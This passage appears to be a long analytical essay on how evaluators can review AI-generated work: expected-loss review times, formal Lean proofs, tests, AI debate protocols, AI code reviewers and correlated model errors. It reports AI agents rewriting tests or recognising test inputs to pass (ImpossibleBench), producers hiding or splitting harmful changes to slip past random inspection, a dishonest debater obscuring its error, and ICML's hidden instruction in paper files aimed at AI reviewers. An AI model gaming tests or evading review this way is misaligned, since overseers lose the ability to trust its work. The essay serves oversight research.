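Real checks are less reliable than those in the first two models, which always reveal the truth. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) finds that getting people to report their own performance honestly becomes much harder when checks are noisy. Achim points out that a check in the models of costly verification only tests whether a claim is true, while reviewing a paper also turns its claim into established knowledge. An editor may therefore want a strong paper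 reviewed thoroughly even if nobody suspects its author of exaggerating.

### When the risk or the harm is unknown

Evaluators rarely know *p* exactly, but review time changes slowly with it, so a rough estimate is often good enough. An official who thinks the chance of a fault is equally likely to be 1 or 10 percent should use the average of 5.5 percent and review for 52 minutes.

Guessing too low is usually the more expensive mistake. If the official assumes 1 percent when the true figure is 10, review and missed faults together cost $268 more than they needed to. Assuming 10 percent when the true figure is 1 wastes only $56.

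Uncertainty about *K* can change the answer much more. Suppose there is a 0.2 percent chance that the work contains a fault. A fault would usually do $1,000 of harm, but has a one in 100 chance of doing $10 million. The average harm per fault is about $101,000, so the evaluator should spend 32 minutes on the work. If the chance of the $10 million disaster is only one in 10,000, the average falls to about $2,000 and the formula gives a review time of zero. An evaluator may have no good way to tell which estimate is right, since an audit would need thousands of faults to measure such small chances.

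The formula can also go wrong when faults are very hard to find. For the work with a 10 percent chance of a $10,000 fault, the best review time rises from 64 minutes to 161 if review finds faults a fifth as quickly as in the table. But if review finds them a twenty-fifth as quickly, so that the chance of missing one halves about every six hours, the formula gives a review time of zero, although the expected loss is still $1,000. That doesn't make the work safe to accept. The evaluator should compare the expected loss with what the work is worth, and may have to refuse it. The same applies to an overseer who receives AI-written code or proofs that are too hard to check.

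### Disguised work and small faults

A producer who knows which works get little review can make a risky one look routine. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that in areas such as fraud detection and content moderation, people will try to stay just below a fixed threshold for checking. They suggest choosing what to inspect partly at random while still giving riskier cases more attention.

Random inspection works better against repeated cheating than against a single attack. If the official reads one in 20 routine changes and a producer hides ten harmful ones among them, the official has a 40 percent chance of reading at least one. But a producer who hides a single disastrous change has a 95 percent chance of getting it through. When the stakes are high, the official should therefore judge a change by what it could affect, not by how the producer describes it. The town could require full review of any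 change to the chlorine software, even one labelled as a spelling correction.

Producers can also avoid review by dividing their work. A change with a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 fault should get 18 minutes of review. If its author splits it into five parts, each with a 0.2 percent chance, none gets reviewed, even though the total risk is the same. The official can prevent this by adding up the risk of related changes before deciding what to read.

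Small risks can add up even without any attempt at deception. If a company's AI agents make 100,000 routine changes a year, each with an expected loss of $20, expected losses total $2 million. If the faults are unrelated, it still makes sense to follow the rule and leave the changes unread, because reading each for one minute would cost $200,000 and prevent only about $98,000 of harm.

But the faults may have a common cause, especially if one AI model wrote all the changes. The company could check a random sample of 1,000 changes for an hour each, for $120,000. If a single recurring mistake caused all the faults, this check would have an 85 percent chance of finding it, and the company could then correct it everywhere. *K* should therefore be the total harm from all the faults that one discovery could prevent.

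### Evaluators who may not refuse

Some officials must consider whatever people send them. An American federal judge, for example, can't ignore a complaint even if an AI model wrote it in a minute. *Pro Se Automation* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share of civil cases in which people represented themselves rose from a long-term average of 11 percent to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. The study covered more than 4.5 million cases and excluded those brought by prisoners, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*.

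The increase was concentrated in types of cases that rely on formulaic documents. Self-represented cases did not end any sooner than before, and in 2025 they added 158 percent more entries to each court's records in their first 180 days than the average before AI.

Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that the detector flagged AI-generated text in 0.1 percent of complaints from 2019 to 2022, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026. With only 200 complaints, the last figure could easily be five points too high or too low. The detector flagged almost nothing from the early years, which suggests that it seldom mistakes a person's writing for a model's.

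*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) finds a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs. It also finds signs of AI drafting in 13.9 percent of recent complaints that didn't use a standard form. That is probably too few to explain the whole increase, though some people may have asked a chatbot how to sue and then written the complaint themselves.

Judges dismissed about 60 percent of self-represented cases before AI and 63 percent afterwards, according to eDiscovery Today. A case that avoids dismissal isn't necessarily a good one, but these figures give judges little reason to assume the new cases are much worse than the old ones. Even if courts had no duty to consider low-effort complaints, a court that ignored them would probably turn away many people with a real grievance.

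When reviewers have a duty to consider every submission, each one requires a minimum review time, so the expected-loss rule can apply only to the hours left over. Suppose a court office has 1,000 hours and must spend at least 15 minutes on each filing. With 3,000 filings, it has 250 hours left for the difficult ones, and with 4,000 it has none.

Even when courts have time, they also have a reason not to follow the rule, because people's right to a hearing doesn't depend only on how much they stand to lose. If a judge's first impression has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, then on the earlier figures a tenant's dispute over a $500 deposit would get four more minutes, while a company's dispute over $5 million would get more than three hours. A court could measure harm in something other than dollars, since the $500 may matter more to the tenant than the $5 million does to the company, but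 the time each case got would still depend on how much the parties stood to lose.

Other laws limit how much work each submission can require. In Britain, public authorities must answer requests for information, and Public Sector Executive reports that this applies whether a person or an AI wrote the request. *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), from the ICO, the country's information regulator, describes growing strain from AI-written requests, some of which misquote the law. The law firm Clarke Willmott advises authorities to identify requests that may exceed the legal cost limit, which restricts the work on a single request but not how many people may ask.

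American agencies have more freedom when they review public comments on a proposed regulation. Marcum and Paine (2026), drawing on their experience as federal officials, write in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law requires agencies to consider the substance of the distinct arguments but not the number of comments. An agency can therefore group 20,000 comments that make the same argument and answer them once, although grouping them takes longer if AI has worded each one differently.

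Counting comments can also mislead an agency. In 2025, more than 20,000 comments opposing a proposed fee on gas heaters reached a California air-quality agency through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaign platform. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written. Five replied, and three knew nothing about the messages. Nobody outside the company knows how it used AI, and five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were false.

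The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five. The agency had estimated that the proposal would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths, so an audit of the comments would have been worth a great deal of staff time. Interviewing 300 randomly chosen senders for ten minutes each would have taken 50 hours, plus the time to reach them, and would have measured the share of false comments to within about six percentage points.

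## Work that arrives with evidence cheap to check

Under the expected-loss rule, the best review time depends partly on how quickly the official finds faults, which the producer can change. With the earlier figures, the best review time for a work with a 10 percent chance of a $10,000 fault was 64 minutes. If the producer supplies evidence that lets the official find faults ten times as fast, the best review time drops to 11 minutes and the remaining expected loss from $40 to $4.

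A second alternative to the matching norm is therefore to require producers to make their work easier to check, however much effort it took. This rule gives a sensible result for the retired engineer, who could cite the two pages where the same reservoir appears so that the official could confirm the mistake in five minutes instead of an hour. A consultant who wrote a report in one hour would have to spend some of the 79 hours saved on making it easier to check. The official could get through 80 reports in a 40-hour week only if each took half an hour or less.

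### Hard to find, easy to check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Someone looking for the factors of 8,633 may have to try 23 prime numbers before reaching 89, but can check the answer, 89 × 97, with one multiplication. For a 600-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, no publicly known method finds the factors in a reasonable time, but a computer can check them almost instantly. A Hashcash stamp is also much easier to check than to produce, but it is not evidence about the message it comes with.

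Counterexamples are often easy to check too. The Jacobian conjecture held that certain systems of formulas can always be run backwards. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved it with the help of Claude Fable 5 by giving formulas that meet the conjecture's conditions but produce the same output from different inputs. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that others verified the counterexample within a day using a proof-checking program.

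Most claims that matter to an official are harder to check. One input that crashes a program proves the program has a bug, but no single input can show it is free of bugs. A contractor's signed offer shows that the town can replace its pipes for $10 million, but no document shows that this is the best use of the money.

Evidence can also be quick to examine and still settle very little. You et al. measure the effective cost of checking a claim as c/κ, where *c* is the cost of the check and *κ*, between 0 and 1, is how decisive its result is. A proof that takes 100 hours to check and settles the matter has an effective cost of 100 hours. A simulation that takes five hours but has a *κ* of 0.02 has an effective cost of 250 hours. If anything, the formula understates the simulation's effective cost, because running it 50 times won't settle anything if it misrepresents the real pipes.

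### What a computer can check in a proof

Formal proof comes closest to evidence that is easy to check and decisive. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, back to the axioms of mathematics. In *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Bailey (2026) gives the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack oranges, as an earlier example of formal verification.

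Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work such a check can save. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In the first year after a German prize of 100,000 gold marks was announced in 1908, people produced 621 wrong proofs, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Andrew Wiles presented a serious proof in 1993. Several mathematicians examined it for two months before one asked a question that exposed a gap, which took Wiles another year to repair.

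In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, humans sometimes suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and GPT-6 Astra then translated their argument into Lean.

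| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| New result | Formal proof of a known theorem | New theorem and its formal proof |
| Agents | Dozens | About 10,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 130 billion |
| Cost at $40 per million tokens | $240,000 | $5.2 million |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | About 230,000 |

The costs are rough estimates because they use the public price of Fable 5.2 and leave out the tokens the models read. The second estimate fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives gave reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The Fermat proof is so much longer partly because the agents first had to formalize a lot of number theory that Lean's library lacked.

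Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but nobody has to read them to know that the theorem is true. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had a five-year, £1 million grant to work on formalizing the theorem, describes the check in Xena's *FLT* (2026). It meant compiling the code and running a program called comparator, which confirmed that the code proves the intended statement. Compiling took nearly 20 times as long as for Lean's whole mathematics library, on a machine with 96 processor cores, but the computer did that work. By contrast, the proportional rule would have required 44,000 hours of review for the Navier–Stokes proof.

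Until recently, few authors could have supplied such evidence. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, cites a 2005 estimate that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken 132,800 hours of human work. The model needed 17 hours, so Cook concludes that the effort fell by four orders of magnitude. That overstates the saving, because the 17 hours are elapsed time and don't measure how much computing the model used. The saving is still large enough to change what an evaluator can reasonably ask for.

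Without such evidence, readers have to do the checking. Liu reports that OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts in October, about half of them unverified at release. Within days, the company had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematicians had to check the unverified half themselves or wait for somebody else to do it.

Formal proof also helps people whom nobody will vouch for. Rute (2025) observed in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that hobbyists and some cranks had begun to use Lean to show that their proofs were correct. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to their code as to a famous professor's. An unknown author therefore no longer has to persuade an expert to spend months checking a proof, although the expert still has to find out what the author has proved.

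### What people still have to check

A formal proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement. Suppose a town asks an AI agent to prove, in the proof assistant Lean, that its water supply minus its demand is never negative. Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 equals 0. If the agent uses natural numbers for supply and demand, the statement is true even for a town that runs out of water every summer, and the proof takes one line. Someone who knows Lean would quickly notice this in a short statement, but a statement may depend on hundreds of definitions, any of which could hide a similar mistake.

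The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check against the informal one because it needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. The Navier–Stokes statement also has to define a smooth flow, its energy and the force on it. Liu notes that critics disputed whether OpenAI's formal version matches the informal problem. Lean can't settle this because it works only with the formal version. Mathematicians have to compare the two, though this takes far less time than following the proof.

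Evaluators also have to check what the proof assumes. If an author adds an axiom that contradicts the others, anything can be proved. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard ones. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that Lean displayed as checked because of a bug, which its developers have since fixed. The list of axioms still exposed the trick.

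A proof that Lean accepts also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, ChatGPT silently corrected the factors. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was correct, but the written proof was still wrong.

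Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code uses five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. They conclude that the Lean code is no evidence that the written proof is right, though they don't claim the proof is wrong. Readers can ignore the difference if they only want to know whether the theorem is true, but they have to check the lemma by hand before using it elsewhere.

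Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found similar differences in Anthropic's proof. For example, a curve is normally called "modular" if it has any of several equivalent geometric properties, but the Lean code instead requires two lists of numbers to agree. Asher's AI-assisted audit found no mathematical error, but it did not locate a formal proof connecting the two definitions. Readers can trust a formal proof's final statement with little checking, but anyone who wants to reuse one of the 29,500 theorems beneath it has to find out what that theorem states.

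### Tests, data and structured arguments

Software can come with a proof too, if someone can state exactly what it must do. The town could require a proof that its control program never exceeds the legal limit for chlorine, whatever the sensors report. But a program that never adds any chlorine would satisfy that requirement, so the official would have to set a minimum dose as well. Most programs have no complete list of such requirements, so their producers supply tests instead.

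A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. If a program fails on 10 percent of ordinary inputs, it has a 12 percent chance of passing 20 tests chosen at random, and almost no chance of passing 100. A computer can run all 100 in seconds. Tests are much less likely to catch rare faults. A program that fails on only one input in 10,000 has a 99 percent chance of passing all 100, even if that failure would poison people.

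Those odds also assume that the producer can't tailor the program to the tests. An AI agent told to make the tests pass might rewrite them, or have the program recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed in more than half of the larger software tasks. An evaluator who looked only at the test results would have accepted all of that code.

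The official can prevent the crudest cheating by storing the tests where the agent can't change them and keeping some secret. The official can also check the tests by having a computer insert 20 small faults into the program, one at a time. If the tests catch only ten, they probably miss about half of similar faults. Neither measure helps if the person who wrote the tests misunderstood the legal limit, because the tests will then reject a correct program and pass a dangerous one.

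The consultant can make the pipe report easier to check by supplying its data and the code behind each figure. The official's computer can then recalculate the $10 million estimate in a minute. Recalculating would reveal a mistyped total or an invented result, but it wouldn't catch an error in the data, such as the reservoir being listed twice. A record of where each number came from would help more, because the official could compare a few entries with the waterworks' files.

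Much of the report consists of reasoning that no computer can rerun. Ma argues that checking whether such reasoning is valid takes so long partly because of how authors write. An author has in mind a network of claims, evidence and assumptions, but turns it into linear prose. A reader who reconstructs the network may find that an assumption is missing or that a caveat on page 18 undermines a claim on page 3.

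Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper, and calls it a *blueprint*. It records each claim, definition, assumption and piece of evidence separately, with links showing which support or contradict others. The idea comes from a tool for dividing long Lean proofs into pieces that different people can work on. In the pipe report, the claim that the pipes will fail within ten years might depend on an inspection of 50 pipes and an assumed life of 40 years. An engineer could check the assumed life without reading the chapter on finance.

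Suppose the consultant spends ten hours preparing a blueprint that cuts each official's check from four hours to half an hour. With one official, the blueprint takes more time than it saves. With three, it saves slightly more than it takes, and with 80 it saves the officials 280 hours. Authors therefore have the most reason to provide a blueprint when many people must check the work, but they will seldom do so unasked, since the time saved is other people's.

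However, a link marked "supports" is only the author's opinion. A model can fill in a blueprint as easily as it writes prose, and the official still has to judge whether 50 inspections support a claim about 9,000 pipes. You et al. mention a similar problem with an AI assistant that the NeurIPS conference tried in 2024 for checking papers against its checklist. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could satisfy it with made-up justifications. Ma has built a prototype of the blueprint and presents it as a way to make inspection easier, not to certify that a conclusion is true.

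### Examining only the disputed step

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* for work that no proof or test can settle. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which is right. They hoped the judge could reach the right answer without following the whole argument, because each system has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

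Suppose the cost estimate for the pipes comes from 10,000 calculations in a row. One system defends the total and the other disputes it. The defender states the result after calculation 5,000. If the challenger disputes that result, the mistake must be in the first half; otherwise, it must be in the second. After 14 rounds of halving, one calculation remains, and the judge redoes it. A challenger who knows the correct results can expose any false total, and any challenger who disputes a correct total will lose.

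In the original theory, though, the honest system might need impossibly large amounts of computing to win. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They consider tasks that someone could complete by following written instructions for *T* steps and consulting human judgement along the way. They prove that there are forms of debate in which

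- the honest debater needs only slightly more computing than the task itself, on the order of T × log T steps, even against an opponent with vastly more
- the judge has to answer only a fixed number of questions of human judgement, however large T is.

The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

The result extends to tasks where human judgement varies, so that each question gets a "yes" only with some probability. The guarantee then requires that small errors in these probabilities don't change the outcome much. If an error of one percentage point in every probability can change the probability of the final outcome by at most *K* points, the judge needs to make on the order of *K*² judgements. Raising *K* from 2 to 20 therefore requires about 100 times as many judgements. If *K* grows with the length of the task, the judge's work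 grows too.

The theorem applies only to tasks that people can break down into such instructions, and few people could write them for "decide whether the town should replace its pipes". It also requires the judge to be right about single steps, at least on average. It shows that an honest debater can win, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

Debaters could instead divide the question into smaller ones as they go, but this gives a dishonest system a way to hide a mistake. Suppose it claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides its claim into 100 parts, each stating that no factor lies in a certain range. The opponent can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but this test doesn't reveal the factors. To win, the opponent must say which part is false, and nobody can find that out in a reasonable time.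 The judge could run the same quick test here, but on harder questions the judge may not be able to assess the opponent's reasons for doubt.

The same researchers offered a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true, without having to find the false part. The prover then picks a part and marks its estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

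In the example, the estimator could give each part a 99 percent chance of being true. The prover can't find the factor either, so it can't reliably show that an estimate is wrong. But if the 100 parts were independent, they would have only a 37 percent chance of all being true, which is too low for the judge to accept the claim. The honest system therefore no longer needs far more computing than its opponent.

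This protection works only if true claims have *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive slight changes in the probabilities of their parts. An honest prover whose argument needs all 100 of its steps could lose if the estimator gave each step a 99 percent probability and the judge couldn't tell 99 percent from certainty. To be safe, the prover would need independent lines of support, which some true claims may not have.

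Khan and colleagues tested a simpler kind of debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI models argued for different answers to questions about a story. The judges couldn't read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

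Some of that gain must come from the quotations rather than the dispute. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, separates the two better. Human judges who heard two human debaters were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those who questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Unlike those judges, the official can read the whole pipe report. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat letting AI judges answer alone when the judges had the same information as the debaters.

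### When the value is a matter of judgement

Evaluators need to know whether a result is important as well as correct, and Lean checks only correctness. OpenAI's proof settles two of the official Navier–Stokes statements, both allowing an outside force on the fluid. Liu considers the version without a force much harder and more interesting. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of the version without a force in November, with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but as of Liu's writing they had not released the numerical part and nobody had independently checked the proof. Buzzard, who was already 99.9 percent sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the mathematics from Anthropic's formalization, but he finds it exciting for what it shows about future checking.

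Even if OpenAI had supplied a formal proof with each of its 722 manuscripts, mathematicians would still have had to decide which to study. Spending an hour on each to decide would take one person 18 working weeks. In a short note on AI in science, Ravi expects human understanding to become the bottleneck and points out that it receives far less investment than producing and formally verifying results. Anthropic likewise thinks a formal proof should not replace an explanation people can follow.

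The official also faces a question of value. Evidence can establish what new pipes would cost and how often the old ones burst, but not whether the town should spend $10 million on them or on a school. Even if a debate brought out the strongest reasons on each side, two well-informed judges might still disagree because they want different things for the town.

An evaluator who demands evidence that is easy to check also influences what producers work on. If the town accepts only claims that a computer can confirm, consultants will send precise calculations of pipe diameters and avoid the question of whether to replace the pipes at all. The official could ask for evidence for every calculation and, separately, a page or two of argument about whether to replace the pipes. Someone would still have to read that argument carefully, but would have more time for it because checking the calculations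 would no longer take half a day.

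## AI reviewers for AI-generated work

An AI system may take so many actions that people don't have time to judge each one properly, even though they could judge any one of them with enough time. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks this situation is more central to scalable oversight than the one AI safety researchers often use to explain it, in which an AI system is so advanced that nobody can understand what it does. The aim of scalable oversight is then to get better oversight from each hour of human work. Overseers have to decide how much time to spend on each action, which limits how subtle a fault they can notice.

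The official with 80 pipe reports is in this situation, since each takes only four hours to check. Another AI model could do much of the reading. If it did as much reading and reasoning as the model that wrote the report in the earlier example, each review would cost $12 and all 80 would cost $960, compared with $16,000 for 320 hours of the official's time.

The town could charge each consultant the $12. Checking would then grow with production, and the proportional rule would work again, with computing used for both production and review. A consultant who left 200 agents running overnight would have to pay for reviewing on the same scale.

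The charge would also apply to every attempt. Suppose an AI reviewer rejects 90 percent of faulty reports, and its mistakes on different versions of a report are independent. A consultant who keeps sending new faulty versions will need ten attempts on average to get one accepted, and will pay $120 in charges. That is a weak deterrent when an accepted report earns $5,000, so the official would also have to limit the number of attempts.

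### What AI reviewers find

Prices for AI review vary widely. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used three services that review research papers, two that were free and one that charged $60 a review. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from software, where later bug reports show what a reviewer should have caught.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 584 known bugs to the code changes that introduced them, and gave those changes to AI reviewers. The strongest reviewer found about a third of the bugs, while Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1 percent. Most of these bugs had presumably got past human reviewers, so finding a third of them would be a real gain for a project that had relied only on human reviewers.

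Other tests start from problems that people found. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into automated tests, and AI tools identified about 40 percent of the issues. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) used 1,800 review tasks with human-verified bugs, and the AI reviewers missed more than 20 percent of them. The best model in that test ran the code in fewer than one in ten of its steps, and some AI reviewers relied on misleading descriptions of what a change did.

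Spending more on each review helped, but with diminishing returns. Greater reasoning effort raised a model's score from 36 to 57 percent at 23 times the cost. Suppose the score is the share of bugs found. The formula used earlier for the expected-loss rule assumes that each further minute of review catches the same fraction of the remaining faults. Under that formula, a reviewer that finds 36 percent of bugs for $1 would find almost all of them for $23, but this model still missed 43 percent. The model probably overlooks some kinds of bugs however long it runs, so a town that relies on more computing to review AI-generated work can't count on finding them.

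AI review also takes human time, because somebody has to sort the useful comments from the rest. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) analysed 3,109 pull requests. Maintainers merged 45 percent of those that only AI tools had reviewed and 68 percent of those that only people had reviewed. AI review may not have caused the difference, since maintainers may review the changes they care about themselves. The study also examined 98 pull requests that had only AI review and that maintainers had closed without merging. In 60 percent of these, at most 30 percent of the review was useful.

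If an AI review of a pipe report makes ten comments and the official needs five minutes to judge each, 80 reports take 67 hours. That is far less than 320 hours, but it is still more than a working week and doesn't include time spent looking for faults the AI missed.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the AI reviewer it runs on nearly every code change. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. A person still has to approve each change. Customers can have the tool review a change once or after every revision, and reviewing every revision multiplies the cost. They can also cap their monthly spending, according to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*. Customers would presumably reach the cap, and lose the review, in the months when they have the most code to check.

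AI reviewers of research papers should be compared with human reviewers, who are far from consistent. Kirgis and colleagues report that the NeurIPS conference twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

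### Human reviewers who stop reading

A journal that relies on human reviewers may be getting AI reviews anyway. In *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026), potential reviewers can decline an invitation, read the submission properly, or accept and send in an AI-written report. Reading is less of a burden for more conscientious reviewers.

In the main example, a reviewer who accepts an invitation loses 0.08 to the trouble involved, on a scale where a publication is worth 1 to its author. A report that looks like honest work raises the reviewer's standing by 0.25. An AI report that looks a fraction *γ* as convincing raises it by 0.25 × *γ*. The reviewer therefore gains by sending an AI report without reading the paper when *γ* exceeds 0.08 ÷ 0.25, or 0.32.

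Below that level, one in eight potential reviewers accepts, and all who accept read the paper. Just above it, everyone accepts, but only the same one in eight read the paper. An editor who wants two reviews then needs two invitations instead of about 16, but the chance that at least one of the two reviewers reads the paper is only 23 percent. As AI reports become still more convincing, even the conscientious reviewers gradually stop reading.

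Journals do not seem to have reached that point by 2025. Hakobyan's model predicts a jump there in the share of invitations that reviewers accept, but the share had fallen to 22 percent. The model also leaves out the possibility that reviewers care about a paper for its own sake.

Hakobyan recommends that editors detect and discard AI reports while accepting more papers. Detection makes reviews depend on the papers again, so authors compete by putting more effort into polishing their prose, and a higher acceptance rate makes up for that effort. Editors in the model have a reason to accept more papers only because it assumes they must not leave authors worse off than they were with inattentive reviewers. Detection also has to be good to achieve much, since discarding half of the AI reports raises the share of real reviews from 12.5 percent to only 22 percent.

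ICML, a large machine-learning conference, tried to detect reviews written with AI in 2026. One of its policies banned AI in reviewing, and another let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. Reviewers worked under the ban only if they had said they would accept it. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file telling any AI model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and calculated a 0.01 percent chance of wrongly flagging even one review.

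*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no AI submitted 795 reviews that broke the rule. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because their designated reviewers were among the 506. The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the share among reviewers under the ban must have been higher. Detection relied on hidden text, so it also missed anyone who removed that text or rewrote the model's answer.

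The organisers do not judge the quality of these reviews or the reviewers' intentions, but *AI's latest casualty*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls it reasonable to suspect that 51 reviewers who broke the rule in more than half of their reviews had left the thinking to a model. ICML's *LLM Policy* also provides for random assignment to compare outcomes under the two rules, which could show whether AI help makes reviews worse.

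Punishment on this scale may deter people even if detection is poor. Hakobyan's reviewers don't anticipate detection, but suppose they did, and that an AI report looked 60 percent as convincing as a real one. If each reviewer who was caught lost a submission of their own with a 30 percent chance of acceptance, worth 0.3, sending an AI report would no longer be worthwhile once editors caught about 16 percent of AI reports.

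Companies can face the same problem when employees approve AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues describe research in which many AI-generated changes received no review. When people were involved, they often steered the agent instead of examining the code independently. A person's approval of a change is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

If the official's model tends to make the same mistakes as the consultant's model, it will approve many of them. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that a producer and a reviewer, or several reviewers, tend to make together.

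*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

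Suppose a model answers such questions and gets 20 percent wrong, and an equally accurate model reviews the answers, approving each one that matches its own. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would approve about 7 percent of the writer's mistakes. If instead the reviewer is wrong on half of the questions that the writer gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, it approves 30 percent of the writer's mistakes.

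Using a reviewer model from a different company may not reduce shared mistakes much. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company shared mistakes only about two percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. More accurate models had more correlated errors, regardless of company. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answer is wrong. An overseer who uses an older, better-understood model to check a newer one should therefore expect false alarms on some of the newer model's best work.

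Asking many models and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Some of that gap may be due simply to weaker models outvoting the best one. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answer. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right about as often.

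### When copies outvote careful work

A reader with too many papers to read could ask an AI model what most of them conclude. Kuhle works out when such a summary can be trusted. He considers a question with two possible answers. Careful authors investigate it independently, and each is correct with probability *q*. A share *s* of papers adopts one AI model's answer without independent work, so these papers are either all correct or all wrong.

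Suppose the AI is wrong. The correct papers are then the careful ones that got it right, a share q × (1 − s) of the literature. They form a majority only if

s < 1 − 1/(2q).

If careful papers are right 80 percent of the time, the summary repeats the AI's mistake once more than 37.5 percent of papers copy the AI, no matter how many papers there are.

Suppose an AI referee also decides which papers get published. It accepts every paper that agrees with its answer but only a share *r* of those that disagree. When the AI is wrong, the papers that disagree with it are the correct ones. The limit falls to 1 − 1/(q × (1 + r)), which is about 17 percent when q is 0.8 and the referee accepts half of the papers that disagree. The table shows what happens to 1,000 papers at the same q when the AI is wrong.

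| Papers that copy the AI | Without AI review | After AI review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 720 right, 280 wrong | 360 right, 280 wrong |
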